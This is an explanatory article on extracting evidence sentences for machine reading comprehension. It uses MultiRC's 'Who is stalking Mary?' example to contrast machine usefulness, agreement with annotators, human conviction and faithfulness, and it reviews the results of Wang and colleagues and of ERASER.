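# Extracted evidence sentences: when what helps a neural reader also convinces people

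## Evidence sentences and the different ways they can be good

Machine reading comprehension is a task in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. A program receives a text and a question about it, and has to answer from the text. The task resembles a school reading test, and some of the question collections that researchers use come from school exams. In one common form, the program copies a run of words from the text as its answer. In another, multiple choice, it picks from prewritten options, and the correct one often does not appear word for word in the text.

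Some question-answering systems pick out a few sentences from a text and answer from those alone. Users often see the same sentences presented as the reason for the answer. Whether they are a good reason depends on what "good" means, and researchers have measured at least four different things under that name.

### Readers and extractors

The reader is the model that answers the question. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017) used the name in describing a system where a Document Retriever looked for relevant Wikipedia articles and a Document Reader answered questions from them. In a multiple-choice task, the reader takes in the text, the question and the answer options, scores each option, and picks the one with the highest score. When several options may be right, it classifies each one separately as true or false.

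The extractor is the model or rule that picks which sentences the neural reader, or a person, will see. It usually scores every sentence for relevance to the question and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Extractors differ in how many sentences they keep. *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents* (Min, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) sets a threshold on the score, so some questions can get one sentence and others several. *Evidence Sentence Extraction for Machine Reading Comprehension* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) trains its extractor without human labels and keeps a fixed number of sentences per question.

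Evidence sentences are sentences taken word for word from a text to support an answer. Many papers use the wider term "rationale", which covers any part of the input, down to single words, that a person or system has marked as support for an output.

### "Who is stalking Mary?"

*Looking Beyond the Surface* (Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2018) introduced MultiRC, a collection of short paragraphs with multiple-choice questions that are meant to require more than one sentence of the paragraph to answer. One example uses a paragraph from the plot summary of a horror film, with the question "Who is stalking Mary?" The paper includes six sentences of the paragraph, shortened below.

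| Sentence | Content | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Mary Murdock hears noises in the garage and finds a bleeding man stuck on the bumper of her jeep. | An unnamed man |
| 5 | In a panic, she hits him with a golf club. | He is now "the man she hit" |
| 10 | The news identifies the missing man as Timothy Emser, a kindergarten teacher. | A full name |
| 12 | Her boyfriend Rick joins the cover-up, goes to the body to fetch evidence, and dies; he ends up in Emser's grave. | Rick is dead |
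| 13 | Emser turns out to have survived. | The supposed victim is alive |
| 15 | "He stalks Mary many ways." | The stalking, with only a pronoun for the stalker |

The six answer options are "Timothy", "Timothy's girlfriend", "the man she hit", "Rick", "Murdock" and "her boyfriend". "Timothy" and "the man she hit" are correct. Khashabi and colleagues name sentences 3, 5, 10, 13 and 15 as the ones to combine.

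Only sentence 15 mentions stalking, and it does not name anyone. Sentence 13 gives a living man the pronoun can refer to, but only by surname. Sentence 10 connects the surname to "Timothy", which gives the first correct option. For the second, one has to go back to the garage in sentences 3 and 5 and infer that the man on the bumper is the missing teacher. None of the six sentences states this outright. People make the connection without noticing, which is partly why the example is useful. It shows that a list of sentences can be complete by an annotator's standard and still require a person to infer a step.

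### Why systems extract sentences

The oldest motive for extracting evidence sentences is to give the neural reader less to read. Long documents take time to process, as the survey *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019) explains, and a quick first pass for the relevant sentences saves some of that time. Min and colleagues started from the observation that most questions in the collections they examined needed only one or a few sentences, so most of the work of reading a full document was spent on text irrelevant to the answer.

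Researchers have the same motive when they work on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a large language model looks up documents before it answers. *EnComp* (2026) describes a small model that scores each sentence by how much it helps a passage answer the question. In training, the scores come from blanking out text. *S2G-RAG* (2026) describes a system that searches in several rounds and carries forward only the sentences its extractor selects.

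Accuracy is a second motive, because some of the material in a text can mislead a reader. Min and colleagues had in mind adversarial sentences, which testers add to a passage to draw a reader towards a wrong answer. A reader that never receives such a sentence cannot be misled by it. But the extractor can also remove information the reader needs. In the Mary example, if it drops sentence 10, the first name "Timothy" disappears from the printed sentences, and no reader can recover it from the rest.

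Another reason to extract evidence sentences is to show support for an answer. Wang and colleagues complained in 2019 that multiple-choice readers took in a whole document but seldom explained their answers, whereas people taking a reading test naturally point to sentences in the text to defend theirs. The concern persists with newer models. In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) study classifiers built from language models that choose among options without first writing out any reasoning. They call the ability to point to evidence central to trusting and understanding these models, and test for it on seven datasets, including MultiRC. Sun (2026) writes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that users in high-stakes settings such as fact-checking care how a model reached its answer because they have to decide whether and how to rely on it.

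For the first two motives, the sentences pass from one model to another and nobody has to look at them. Whether a person would find them odd matters only once a system shows them to a user.

### Four properties

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) wrote in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that give rationales, that the "'quality' of extracted rationales will depend on their intended use". Four properties of evidence sentences need separate names.

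Machine usefulness is how well a neural reader answers questions when it receives only the extracted sentences instead of the full text. Researchers measure it by counting the reader's correct answers. Wang and colleagues used this test and described it as an indirect evaluation of the sentences' quality.

Agreement with annotators is the overlap between the extracted sentences and the annotated evidence, the sentences that human annotators marked as needed to answer the question. The usual score is evidence F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of extracted sentences that the annotators marked) and recall (the share of marked sentences that the extractor found).

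Human conviction is how far evidence sentences alone lead people to give, or believe, the answer those sentences are meant to support. Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues measured it in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (2019). They showed people a question, its answer options and one sentence that a model had chosen to support a particular option, then counted how often people picked that option. The supported option could be wrong, so a system that is good at convincing people can also convince them of a wrong answer.

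Faithfulness means that the evidence is what the model actually relied on. DeYoung and colleagues test it by removing the evidence from the text and measuring how much the model's confidence falls (comprehensiveness), or by keeping only the evidence and measuring how closely the output matches the output on the full text (sufficiency). Sufficiency resembles machine usefulness, since both tests give the model only the extracted part, but machine usefulness compares the model's answer with the correct one, while sufficiency compares it with the model's own answer on the full text, even if that answer is wrong.

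Much of the literature uses one word, plausibility, for both agreeing with annotators and convincing people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that this definition applies regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation faithful. In practice, many researchers score plausibility by comparing a model's selection with human markings, which Sun calls a proxy.

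Annotators' choices are probably an imperfect proxy for what convinces users. An annotator has the whole text and knows the answer, or has worked it out, while a user who sees three extracted sentences may have neither. The annotator records which sentences the answer rests on, but the user wants to know whether the extracted sentences are enough to accept it.

Sun also separates plausibility from utility, which is whether an explanation helps a user achieve a goal such as catching the model's errors. Convincing sentences can also lack utility if they make people accept wrong answers.

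### The properties come apart

The Mary question is simple enough to show how a sentence can have one of these properties but lack another. The cases below are thought experiments.

Sentence 15, "He stalks Mary many ways," is part of the annotated evidence, so an extractor that returns it improves in both precision and recall. But neither a neural reader nor a person can identify the stalker from this sentence alone, because "he" rules out only the girlfriend and Mary Murdock herself, leaving four other options. The sentence agrees with the annotators' choice, but by itself it does little to help a neural reader or convince a person.

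Sentence 10, the news report about the missing teacher, is different because it can help a neural reader without convincing a person. Suppose the neural reader has learned to favour options whose words occur in the text. Given only this sentence, it finds "Timothy", marks that option as true, and is right. A person who reads the same sentence learns that a teacher has gone missing but sees nothing about stalking. If forced to choose, this person might also guess Timothy, because his is the only name given. Any test that measures conviction by counting choices would therefore count that guess as a belief.

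Sentence 12 is not among the five that Khashabi and colleagues list, so an extractor that returns it loses precision. But it says that Rick died, and because Rick is also the boyfriend, it counts against two of the four wrong options. Someone hesitating between Rick and Timothy might find it the most helpful sentence in the paragraph.

Evidence made up of all five annotated sentences agrees perfectly with the annotation, and would probably convince most people that the answer is "Timothy". It may still not be faithful, because the neural reader may have ignored all five sentences. If bare first names were usually the correct answers to "who" questions in its training data, it could have picked "Timothy" from the list of options without using the plot, and would pick it again if the sentences were removed.

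The reverse happens when the reader is wrong. Suppose it answers "Rick" because sentence 12 mentions Rick repeatedly. Sentence 12 is then the faithful evidence, even though no annotator marked it and it does nothing to justify the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg argue from such cases that tests of faithfulness should not use human labels, because the labels record what the model should have done, and an explanation has to work for incorrect predictions too. People also cannot judge faithfulness by looking at the sentences, because they would have to understand the model already, and then they would not need the explanation.

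One possible solution is to give the reader only the extracted sentences from the passage. DeYoung and colleagues describe the evidence from such a select-then-predict model as faithful by construction. This is partly right, since a reader that received only sentence 10 cannot have relied on sentence 15. But it could still have relied on a single word of sentence 10, or on the answer options alone. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against assuming that any such design is faithful, and ask for the same tests that other explanations have to pass.

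Some researchers who extract evidence don't aim for faithfulness. Cheng and colleagues distinguish information that influenced a model's prediction from information that is relevant to the question, and aim to extract the second. A system with that aim could print the sentences about Emser beside the answer "Rick". This would help a user check the answer, since the sentences contradict it, but it would mislead a user who took them to be the model's reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg give a more serious example, in which a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects how the model reached it. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that setting.

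### The remark by Wang and colleagues

Wang and colleagues tested whether their extracted sentences helped a neural reader answer questions, then cautioned that such sentences "may still fail to convince human readers". They next compared the extracted sentences with those that human annotators had marked. This measured agreement with the annotators, but nobody in the evaluation read the extracted sentences and reported whether they accepted the answer.

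Later work allows several approaches to two empirical questions: do the sentences that help a neural reader also convince people, and does a high evidence F1 show that they do? The answers matter when a system shows users extracted sentences as the reason for its answer, because someone has to decide which of the four properties to claim for those sentences and check whether anyone has tested for it.

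## An extractor trained without human labels, and how its sentences scored

Researchers usually train an extractor on many questions whose evidence sentences people have already marked. Few reading collections come with such marks. Of the three multiple-choice collections that Wang and colleagues used, only MultiRC had them. The other two were RACE (English reading exams for middle and high school students in China) and DREAM (dialogues from English listening exams). RACE alone has almost 88,000 training questions, far too many for a small team to mark by hand.

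When a task only requires copying the answer from the text, the sentence that contains the answer can be labeled as evidence without human annotators. This method fails for multiple choice. In 87% of RACE questions, the correct option does not appear verbatim in the passage, while wrong options can reuse many of its words. Wang and colleagues give the example of a passage about Harvard and the false option "In 1782, Harvard began to teach German." Two sentences of the passage contain almost all of the option's words.

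They therefore used an automatic rule with access to the answer key to produce rough labels. They trained an extractor on these labels and used hand-written indicators to correct some of the rule's mistakes.

### Silver evidence

Silver evidence consists of sentences that an automatic rule has labelled as evidence using the correct answer, as opposed to "gold" labels, which come from people. Wang and colleagues used two such rules. The more elaborate one is an integer linear programme, an optimisation problem in which the objective and the constraints are weighted sums and every unknown is a whole number (here 0 or 1).

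Each word i has a weight vᵢ. The weight is 1 if the word occurs in the correct answer, 0.1 if it occurs in the question but not in the correct answer, and 0 otherwise. The programme looks for at most L sentences whose distinct words have the highest total weight:

maximise Σᵢ vᵢcᵢ

subject to Σⱼ sⱼ ≤ L

sⱼoᵢⱼ ≤ cᵢ for every word i and sentence j

Σⱼ sⱼoᵢⱼ ≥ cᵢ for every word i

Here sⱼ is 1 if the programme selects sentence j, cᵢ is 1 if the selection covers word i, and oᵢⱼ is 1 if word i occurs in sentence j. Together, the last two constraints ensure that a word counts as covered exactly when at least one selected sentence contains it. A word adds its weight only once, however many selected sentences contain it, so the programme favours sentences that cover different words. Long sentences have an advantage because L limits the number of sentences, not their length.

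In a simplified example, the question is "Who is stalking Mary?" and the correct options are "Timothy" and "the man she hit". The example leaves out function words such as "the" and "she", and treats different forms of a word as matches, so "hits" covers "hit". "Timothy", "man" and "hit" each have a weight of 1 because they appear in the correct options. "Stalking" and "Mary" appear only in the question, so each has a weight of 0.1.

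| Sentence | Weighted words it covers | Value on its own |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (the man on the bumper) | man, Mary | 1.1 |
| 5 (the golf club) | hit | 1.0 |
| 10 (the news report) | man, Timothy | 2.0 |
| 12 (Rick's death) | none | 0 |
| 13 (Emser survived) | none | 0 |
| 15 (the stalking) | stalking, Mary | 0.2 |

With L = 1, the programme selects sentence 10. With L = 2, it adds sentence 5, for a total of 3.0. Sentence 3 has a higher value than sentence 5 on its own, but it would add only 0.1 because sentence 10 already covers "man". With L = 3, the programme also selects sentence 15 and reaches 3.2, the highest possible total.

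All three selected sentences are among the five that MultiRC lists for this question, so precision is 1, recall is 3/5 and evidence F1 is 0.75. But sentence 13, which reveals that the supposed victim is alive, has no value whatever L is, because it shares no words with the question or the correct options.

The selection also depends on the answer key. If the key wrongly gave "Rick" as the only correct answer, "Rick" would have a weight of 1, and the best selection would be sentences 12 and 15, with a total of 1.2. A reader that matches words would answer "Rick" from these two sentences. The programme finds the best coverage for whatever answer it receives, without checking whether the text supports that answer.

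The simpler rule scores each sentence separately by the words it shares with the question and the correct answer, giving rarer words more weight. Wang and colleagues used this rule for MultiRC and DREAM, and the integer linear programme for RACE, where the programme worked better. The Mary example therefore illustrates the programme but does not reproduce their silver evidence for MultiRC.

They set L to 3 for RACE and DREAM and to 5 for MultiRC because, they say, many MultiRC questions have more than five annotated sentences. That is hard to reconcile with their own count, an average of 2.3 annotated sentences per question and a maximum of 6. Khashabi and colleagues report nearly the same average, 2.37. An extractor that always returned five sentences would return mostly unannotated ones.

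### Training the extractor

Neither rule can run on a new question, because a new question comes without an answer key. The extractor has to manage without it. Wang and colleagues built theirs by fine-tuning the first GPT, a language model that OpenAI released in 2018. For each sentence of a text, the extractor receives the sentence, the question and all the answer options, with no sign of which option is correct. It then gives the sentence a probability:

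Pᵢ = exp(w · hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(w · hⱼ)

The vector hᵢ is GPT's internal representation of sentence i together with the question and options, and w is a vector of weights learned in training. The probabilities of all sentences in a text add up to 1. Training brings these probabilities closer to the labels, and at test time the extractor passes the three or five sentences with the highest probabilities to the reader.

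Labels from a word-matching rule contain many errors, which an extractor could learn. To reduce these errors, Wang and colleagues used a method that Wang and Poon (2018) developed in *Deep Probabilistic Logic* to extract facts from biomedical articles. In one example from that paper, a database of known drug-gene interactions supplies rough labels for passages that mention a drug and a gene together, and a hand-written rule counts against passages that look like citations. Such sources often contradict each other, so the method estimates how reliable each one is.

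Deep probabilistic logic treats the correct label of each sentence as unknown. An indicator is a condition on the labels with a weight attached. When a set of labels meets the condition, the indicator raises the probability of that set. The extractor's own estimates also count, so the full model is

P(K, Y | X) ∝ Πᵥ exp(wᵥfᵥ(X, Y)) · Πᵢ Ψ(Xᵢ, Yᵢ)

where X stands for the inputs, Y for the unknown labels and K for the set of indicators. The function fᵥ records whether the labels meet the condition of indicator v, wᵥ is the weight of that indicator, and Ψ is the extractor's estimate. Suppose one indicator with a weight of 1 favours a sentence and another with a weight of 0.5 counts against it (both weights are invented). Together they multiply the odds that the sentence is evidence by exp(0.5), or about 1.65. A confident extractor can still outweigh them.

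Training alternates between two steps. The first computes a probability for each label while keeping the indicator weights and the extractor fixed. The second retrains the extractor with these probabilities as labels and adjusts the weights, so that an indicator that often conflicts with the other evidence counts for less. The steps repeat until the extractor and the indicators largely agree. After training, only the extractor is used.

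### The indicators

Wang and colleagues wrote the indicators by hand and varied them slightly between collections. A sentence should have 5 to 40 tokens (words and punctuation marks) and be between half and three times as long as the correct answer. It should name a person if the question is a "who" question, and include a time expression if it is a "when" question. Other indicators cover whether the sentence and question are similar in meaning, have common-sense links between their words, and express the same sentiment.

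A few indicators relate several sentences to each other. Neighbouring sentences tend to have the same label, the evidence for one question should lie within a window of eight sentences, and different questions should not share most of their evidence.

These conditions are rough, as the Mary question shows. Sentence 5, "Panicked, she hits him with a golf club," is annotated evidence but does not name a person. Sentences 3 and 15 are twelve sentences apart, so the annotated set breaks the eight-sentence condition. Other indicators can compensate, but these conditions count against the set that people chose.

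One indicator comes from a neural reader, GPT, which Wang and colleagues first trained to answer questions from full texts. They then replaced each text with small samples of its sentences and checked which samples still led to the correct answer. Each sentence in a successful sample of n sentences received a reward of 1/n, so each sentence in a successful group of three earned a third. To keep the number of combinations manageable, they assumed the evidence lay within a window of three sentences.

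This indicator builds machine usefulness into the training labels, so one would expect the extractor to choose sentences that suit a neural reader. It can also reward shortcuts. In the Mary paragraph, no three-sentence window includes both sentence 10, which gives the name "Timothy", and sentence 15, which mentions the stalking. Sentence 10 still earns a reward from a sample in which the reader simply picks up the name from it.

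### How well a reader answered from the sentences

To measure how useful the sentences were to a machine, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT as the reader. They used the 953 questions in the MultiRC development set because the test set's answers were not public.

The main score on MultiRC is also an F1 score, but it is computed over answer options instead of sentences. For each question, precision is the share of the reader's chosen options that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct options that it chose. Khashabi and colleagues average precision and recall separately over all questions and call the harmonic mean of the two averages the macro F1. Exact match is stricter and counts only questions where the reader classified every option correctly.

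| What the reader received | Macro F1 | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Five random sentences | 65.3 | 7.2 |
| Full text | 68.7 | 11.0 |
| Five sentences from an extractor trained on silver evidence alone | 70.2 | 12.7 |
| Five sentences from an extractor trained with deep probabilistic logic | 70.5 | 13.3 |
| Five sentences from an extractor trained on human labels | 72.3 | 19.2 |
| Annotated evidence | 78.1 | 28.6 |

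A program that marks every option as correct, without reading anything, already gets a macro F1 of 61.0. The reader scores only 4.3 points higher when given five random sentences. People score 86.4 on the same measure.

The reader scored 1.8 points higher on the extracted sentences than on the full text, even though the extractor had removed about two thirds of the text. This is a small gain, and Wang and colleagues do not report how much the scores vary between training runs. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, trained a different model, BERT, on the full texts of MultiRC three times and found a standard deviation of 1.3 points in its answer F1. It is safer to conclude that the reader did about as well on the extracted sentences as on the full text.

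Deep probabilistic logic made little difference on MultiRC compared with training the extractor on silver evidence alone. It raised the macro F1, which averages over questions, by 0.3 points, but lowered the F1 computed over all answer options together from 68.6 to 67.8.

The results on the other two collections are similar. On the DREAM test set, the reader answered 55.1% of questions correctly from the full dialogue and 57.7% from three extracted sentences. Sentences extracted without deep probabilistic logic gave 56.3%. On the RACE test set, where passages average 17.6 sentences, accuracy was 56.8% with the full passage and 58.9% with three extracted sentences. But GPT's creators had reported 59.0% for the same model with full passages, and against that baseline the extracted sentences lower accuracy by 0.1 points instead of raising it by 2.1. A second reader, Co-Matching, improved from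 50.4% with the full passage to 51.6% with the extracted sentences.

The choice of sentences mattered. The GPT reader's accuracy was 49.9% with three random sentences from each RACE passage, and 54.8% at best with three chosen using InferSent, a general-purpose model for comparing sentences. When Wang and colleagues kept the whole passage and placed special markers around the extracted sentences, accuracy was 59.8%, slightly higher than with the extracted sentences alone. This suggests that three sentences were sometimes too few.

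### How far the sentences agreed with annotators

Wang and colleagues compared the extracted sentences with human annotations, using the evidence annotations that came with MultiRC. For RACE, two annotators marked evidence for 500 development questions from RACE-Middle, the middle school part of the collection. The table shows the evidence F1 scores from these comparisons beside the reader's results on the same kinds of sentences. The reader's score is macro F1 for MultiRC and accuracy for RACE-Middle, so it can't be compared across the two collections.

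| Collection | Sentences | Evidence F1 | Reader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | Silver evidence | 53.0 | not reported |
| MultiRC | Extractor trained on silver evidence | 60.8 | 70.5 |
| MultiRC | Extractor trained on human labels | 63.1 | 72.3 |
| RACE-Middle | Silver evidence | 59.9 | 73.2 |
| RACE-Middle | Extractor trained on silver evidence | 57.5 | 63.2 |

On MultiRC, the extractor's sentences match human annotations 7.8 points better than the silver labels it was trained on do. This can happen because a model that has to find one pattern across thousands of questions cannot reproduce errors that follow no pattern. Training on human labels would have added only another 2.3 points, so most of the remaining disagreement must have other causes, perhaps including the annotations themselves.

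On RACE-Middle, silver evidence agrees with the annotators slightly better than the extracted sentences do, by 2.4 points. But the reader answers 73.2% of the questions correctly from silver evidence and 63.2% from extracted sentences, a difference of ten points.

The two comparisons do not match perfectly, because the accuracy figures cover the whole RACE-Middle development set and the evidence F1 scores cover only the annotated questions. Wang and colleagues also describe the extractor in the agreement test only as trained on silver evidence, so it is unclear whether they used deep probabilistic logic. This hardly affects the contrast, since the reader's accuracy with the extractor trained without it was 62.5%.

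### Why silver evidence helps the reader so much

Silver sentences come from the passage, so they cannot contain facts that the full passage lacks. Yet the same reader answers 55.6% of the RACE-Middle development questions correctly when given the full passage, 17.6 points lower than with silver evidence. Removing distracting text could explain part of this gap. But the extractor also cuts the passage down to three sentences, and with those the reader answers only 63.2% correctly.

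The other ten points probably come from the selection itself. Suppose a passage mentions a market, a school and a hospital, and the question asks where a girl went after lunch. If the correct answer is "the school", the integer linear programme gives "school" a weight of 1 and "market" and "hospital" no weight, so it tends to keep a sentence about the school and drop those about the other two places. A reader can then find the answer by choosing the only place left, without working out where the girl went. The sentence about the school may not even mention her.

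Silver evidence gives away information about the correct answer, so a reader trained on it can learn to choose the option whose words appear in the sentences. Wang and colleagues call the reader's result with silver evidence their current "supervised upper bound". On the full RACE test set it is 72.8%, close to the 73.3% that paid online workers achieved. To reach 72.8%, an extractor would have to work out the correct answer before choosing sentences, as well as become better at recognising relevant ones.

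Annotators look for sentences that justify the answer, and a sentence can share words with the answer without justifying it. This would explain why access to the answer key raises the reader's accuracy by ten points but agreement with annotators by only 2.4. A high reader score is therefore weak evidence of good sentences whenever the correct answer was used to select them.

### Human labels and machine usefulness

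The MultiRC results show that the evidence people choose can also help a neural reader. The human-annotated evidence gave the reader a macro F1 of 78.1, the highest of any input Wang and colleagues tried on that dataset, compared with 68.7 for the full text.

Some of this advantage may also come from the annotators' knowing the answer when they chose the sentences. They had written the questions themselves, and Khashabi and colleagues asked them to provide a correct answer and the numbers of the sentences needed to reach it. Wang and colleagues did not report the reader's score on silver evidence for MultiRC, so there is no way to tell whether the human choices would have beaten a selection based on the answer key.

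Comparing the two extractors is fairer because neither has the answer key at test time. The one trained on human labels scored 2.3 points higher in evidence F1 than the one trained on silver evidence. With its sentences, the reader also scored 1.8 points higher in macro F1 and 5.9 points higher in exact match. These differences are modest and come from a single development set, but they all favour the human labels.

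### What the "human evaluation" measured

Wang and colleagues report these overlap scores under the heading "Human Evaluation", but nobody had judged whether the extracted sentences were convincing. The MultiRC annotators could not have, because they worked before the extractor existed. The doctoral thesis *Knowledge Efficient Deep Learning for Natural Language Processing* (Wang, 2020) repeats the method, the scores and the warning that the sentences might not convince people, again without testing whether they did.

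One step in building MultiRC came closer to such a test. Khashabi and colleagues paired each question with one of its annotated sentences at a time and asked at least three people per pair whether they could answer the question from that sentence. If a majority said yes for any sentence, they dropped the question, since they wanted only questions that required several sentences. For the remaining questions, most of the people shown each annotated sentence had therefore said it was not enough by itself. An extractor still gets credit in evidence F1 for finding one of these sentences.

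### Later extractors without human labels

Several later systems also aimed to train without human evidence labels but got their labels from a different source. Niu, Jiao and colleagues (2020) objected in *A Self-Training Method for Machine Reading Comprehension with Soft Evidence Extraction* that methods like deep probabilistic logic rely on too many external resources and are hard to transfer to other tasks. Their model first learns from correct answers alone and then labels evidence for its own training questions. It keeps the labels for the questions where it is most confident of both the answer and the evidence, and trains again with them. This raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.5% on yes/no questions from CoQA, a collection of conversations about texts. Human evidence labels again helped more, raising accuracy to 82.0%. *U3E* (2022) also cites the high cost of human labels as the reason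 for an unsupervised method.

Glockner and colleagues went furthest in selecting evidence by its usefulness to the model. Their model answers the question from each sentence separately, and once from the question alone. It then gives the answer it is most confident in and presents the corresponding sentence as the evidence. In training, it learns to be confident when a sentence leads to the correct answer, without any indicator or word-matching rule for identifying evidence.

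On MultiRC, this model's answer F1 was 65.2, and a version that also learned from human evidence labels reached 67.4. Evidence F1 was 21.4 without the human labels and 46.1 with them. Neither version could get a very high evidence F1, because each returned a single sentence and every MultiRC question has at least two annotated ones, but this shared limit does not explain the gap. The model without human labels answered almost as well while mostly choosing sentences that the annotators had not marked.

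Its choices were also unstable. Over three training runs, the standard deviation was 15.1 points for its evidence F1 and 3.5 points for its answer F1. Glockner and colleagues suspect that, after an unlucky start, the model can settle on arbitrary features of the text.

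## Scoring extracted sentences against human annotations

An evidence F1 score depends on the human annotation as much as on the extractor. MultiRC's question writers produced the annotation as a by-product of writing the questions, which affects what a high or low score means.

### Where MultiRC's annotated evidence comes from

Khashabi and colleagues hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. They showed each paragraph to five workers and asked each worker to write three to five questions that could be answered from the paragraph but not from any single sentence in it. The workers listed sentence numbers with each question, and those sentences became the annotated evidence.

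Khashabi and colleagues dropped questions that needed fewer than two sentences or more than four. Other workers then checked that no listed sentence was enough by itself to answer the question, and roughly two in five questions failed. In a pilot, the workers' judgements had not agreed well with the researchers' own. The results improved after the researchers told workers not to use background knowledge and, if they said a sentence was enough, encouraged them to guess the answer. The researchers suspect that some workers had only thought they knew the answer, perhaps because the sentence contained a lot of relevant information.

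The 5,825 remaining questions need an average of 2.37 sentences each, out of an average of 14.3 in a paragraph. Some questions exceed the limit of four. The Mary question combines five sentences, and Wang and colleagues counted as many as six for one question.

Each list of sentences records one worker's opinion. Later checks covered single sentences and, for the answer options, whole paragraphs. Khashabi and colleagues do not describe any test of whether the listed sentences were enough together, or whether a different set would have worked as well.

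### Overlap scores on a small example

Let E be the set of extracted sentences and A the set of annotated ones. Then

precision = |E ∩ A| / |E|

recall = |E ∩ A| / |A|

evidence F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where E ∩ A contains the sentences that are in both sets, and the bars stand for the number of sentences in a set. As an invented example, take the question "Whose dog ate the cake?" and this text:

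1. Nina baked a cake for the village fair.
2. Her neighbour Tom owns a dog called Biscuit.
3. It rained all morning before the fair opened.
4. While Nina was looking for an umbrella, Biscuit ate the whole cake.

Suppose the annotated evidence is sentences 2 and 4, and an extractor returns sentences 1 and 4. Precision is 0.5 because half of the returned sentences are correct, and recall is 0.5 because the extractor found half of the evidence. Evidence F1 is therefore also 0.5.

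Token F1 applies the same formulas to words. Sentence 4 has 12 words and the others have 8 each, so the extracted sentences total 20 words, as do the annotated ones, and the two sets share 12. Token F1 is therefore 0.6, which is higher than evidence F1 because the extractor found the longer of the two annotated sentences.

For models that select phrases instead of sentences, DeYoung and colleagues also use intersection-over-union F1 (IOU F1), borrowed from computer vision. They divide the number of words that two pieces of text share by the number that the two cover together. A selected piece counts as a match if the result is above 0.5 for any annotated piece. They then calculate precision and recall by counting matching pieces.

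Suppose a model selects "Tom owns a dog called Biscuit" and "Biscuit ate the whole cake". The first phrase has six of the eight words in sentence 2, so its IOU is 0.75 and it counts as a match. The second has five of the twelve words in sentence 4, so its IOU is 0.42 and it doesn't match. One of the two phrases matches, so IOU F1 is 0.5. Token precision is 1 and token recall is 11/20, so token F1 is 0.71.

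| Selection | Evidence F1 | Token F1 | IOU F1 | Can a person answer from it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences 1 and 4 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | No, the owner is missing |
| The two phrases | not applicable | 0.71 | 0.50 | Yes |
| All four sentences, counted as four pieces | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.67 | Yes |

The first two selections have the same IOU F1, although only the phrases answer the question. Returning the whole text scores well here because half of it is evidence. In a MultiRC paragraph, where about a sixth is evidence, returning everything would score badly.

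According to *A Survey on Explainability in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020), researchers in open-domain question answering often report exact match alongside F1. Exact match is stricter, giving credit only for the complete annotated set with nothing added. For explanations of multiple-choice science questions, researchers have measured how high the annotated facts rank in a list.

### How far people agree with each other

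An extractor's score is hard to judge without knowing how well a second human annotator would score. In DeYoung and colleagues' study, team members marked evidence for 99 MultiRC documents, and their choices had an average F1 of 0.749 against the existing annotation.

They also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters because most sentences are not evidence. Two people who each marked 2 of 14 sentences at random would agree on about three quarters of them, mostly ones that neither had marked. Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On MultiRC, kappa was 0.728.

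When one set of human annotations was scored against another, precision was 0.695 and recall was 0.910. One set therefore contained most of the other plus some extra text, so people seem to disagree mainly about how much to include. Agreement varied a lot between documents, with a standard deviation of 0.265 for F1. It was higher on FEVER, a set of factual claims to check against Wikipedia, where F1 was 0.871 on a sample of only 24 documents. Most FEVER claims need only one sentence of evidence, which leaves less room for disagreement about where the evidence ends.

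An F1 of about 0.75 is therefore a more realistic target on MultiRC than 1. This target is only rough for sentence extractors, because DeYoung and colleagues probably counted words rather than sentences.

### When the answers stay good and the evidence does not

DeYoung and colleagues tested several models that select part of a text and answer from the selection. They treated each MultiRC answer option as a separate item to label true or false. The answer score below is an F1 averaged over these two labels, so it cannot be compared with the macro F1 that Khashabi and colleagues use.

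| Model | Trained on human evidence labels | Answer score | Token F1 | IOU F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word selector and reader, trained together | Yes | 0.655 | 0.456 | 0.271 |
| Word selector and reader, trained together | No | 0.648 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Sentence selector, then reader (older recurrent network) | Yes | 0.614 | 0.140 | 0.136 |
| Sentence selector, then reader (BERT) | Yes | 0.633 | 0.412 | 0.416 |

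The word selector trained without evidence labels has a token F1 of zero, but its answer score is only 0.007 lower than that of the version trained with labels. The selector learned by trying out selections and reinforcing those that led to correct answers. DeYoung and colleagues say its token F1 is zero because this training process broke down in this run.

A token F1 of exactly zero means that the model selected either nothing or only unmarked words. Selecting the whole text would have given a recall of 1 and a token F1 of about 0.3. Training penalised long selections, so the model likely selected nothing or almost nothing. It probably answered mostly from the question and the answer option, which were also in its input. The comparison with human annotations revealed this failure, which was not visible from the answer score alone.

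The failed run is an extreme case, but the two scores are only loosely related in the other models too. The BERT sentence selector agrees with the annotators far better than the recurrent one does, with a token F1 0.272 higher, but its answer score is only 0.019 higher.

The ranking also depends on the overlap measure. The word selector with evidence labels has the highest token F1, but the BERT sentence selector has the highest IOU F1. Scattered words can add up to a fair share of the annotated text without covering more than half of any one piece, which matters to users because they have to read the selection.

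DeYoung and colleagues also evaluated methods that give every word an importance score instead of selecting text. They measured these methods by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all cut-offs. On MultiRC, the best method reached 0.244, compared with 0.186 for random scores. Most of the words these methods ranked as important for the model were not the ones people had marked.

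### How the number of sentences limits the score

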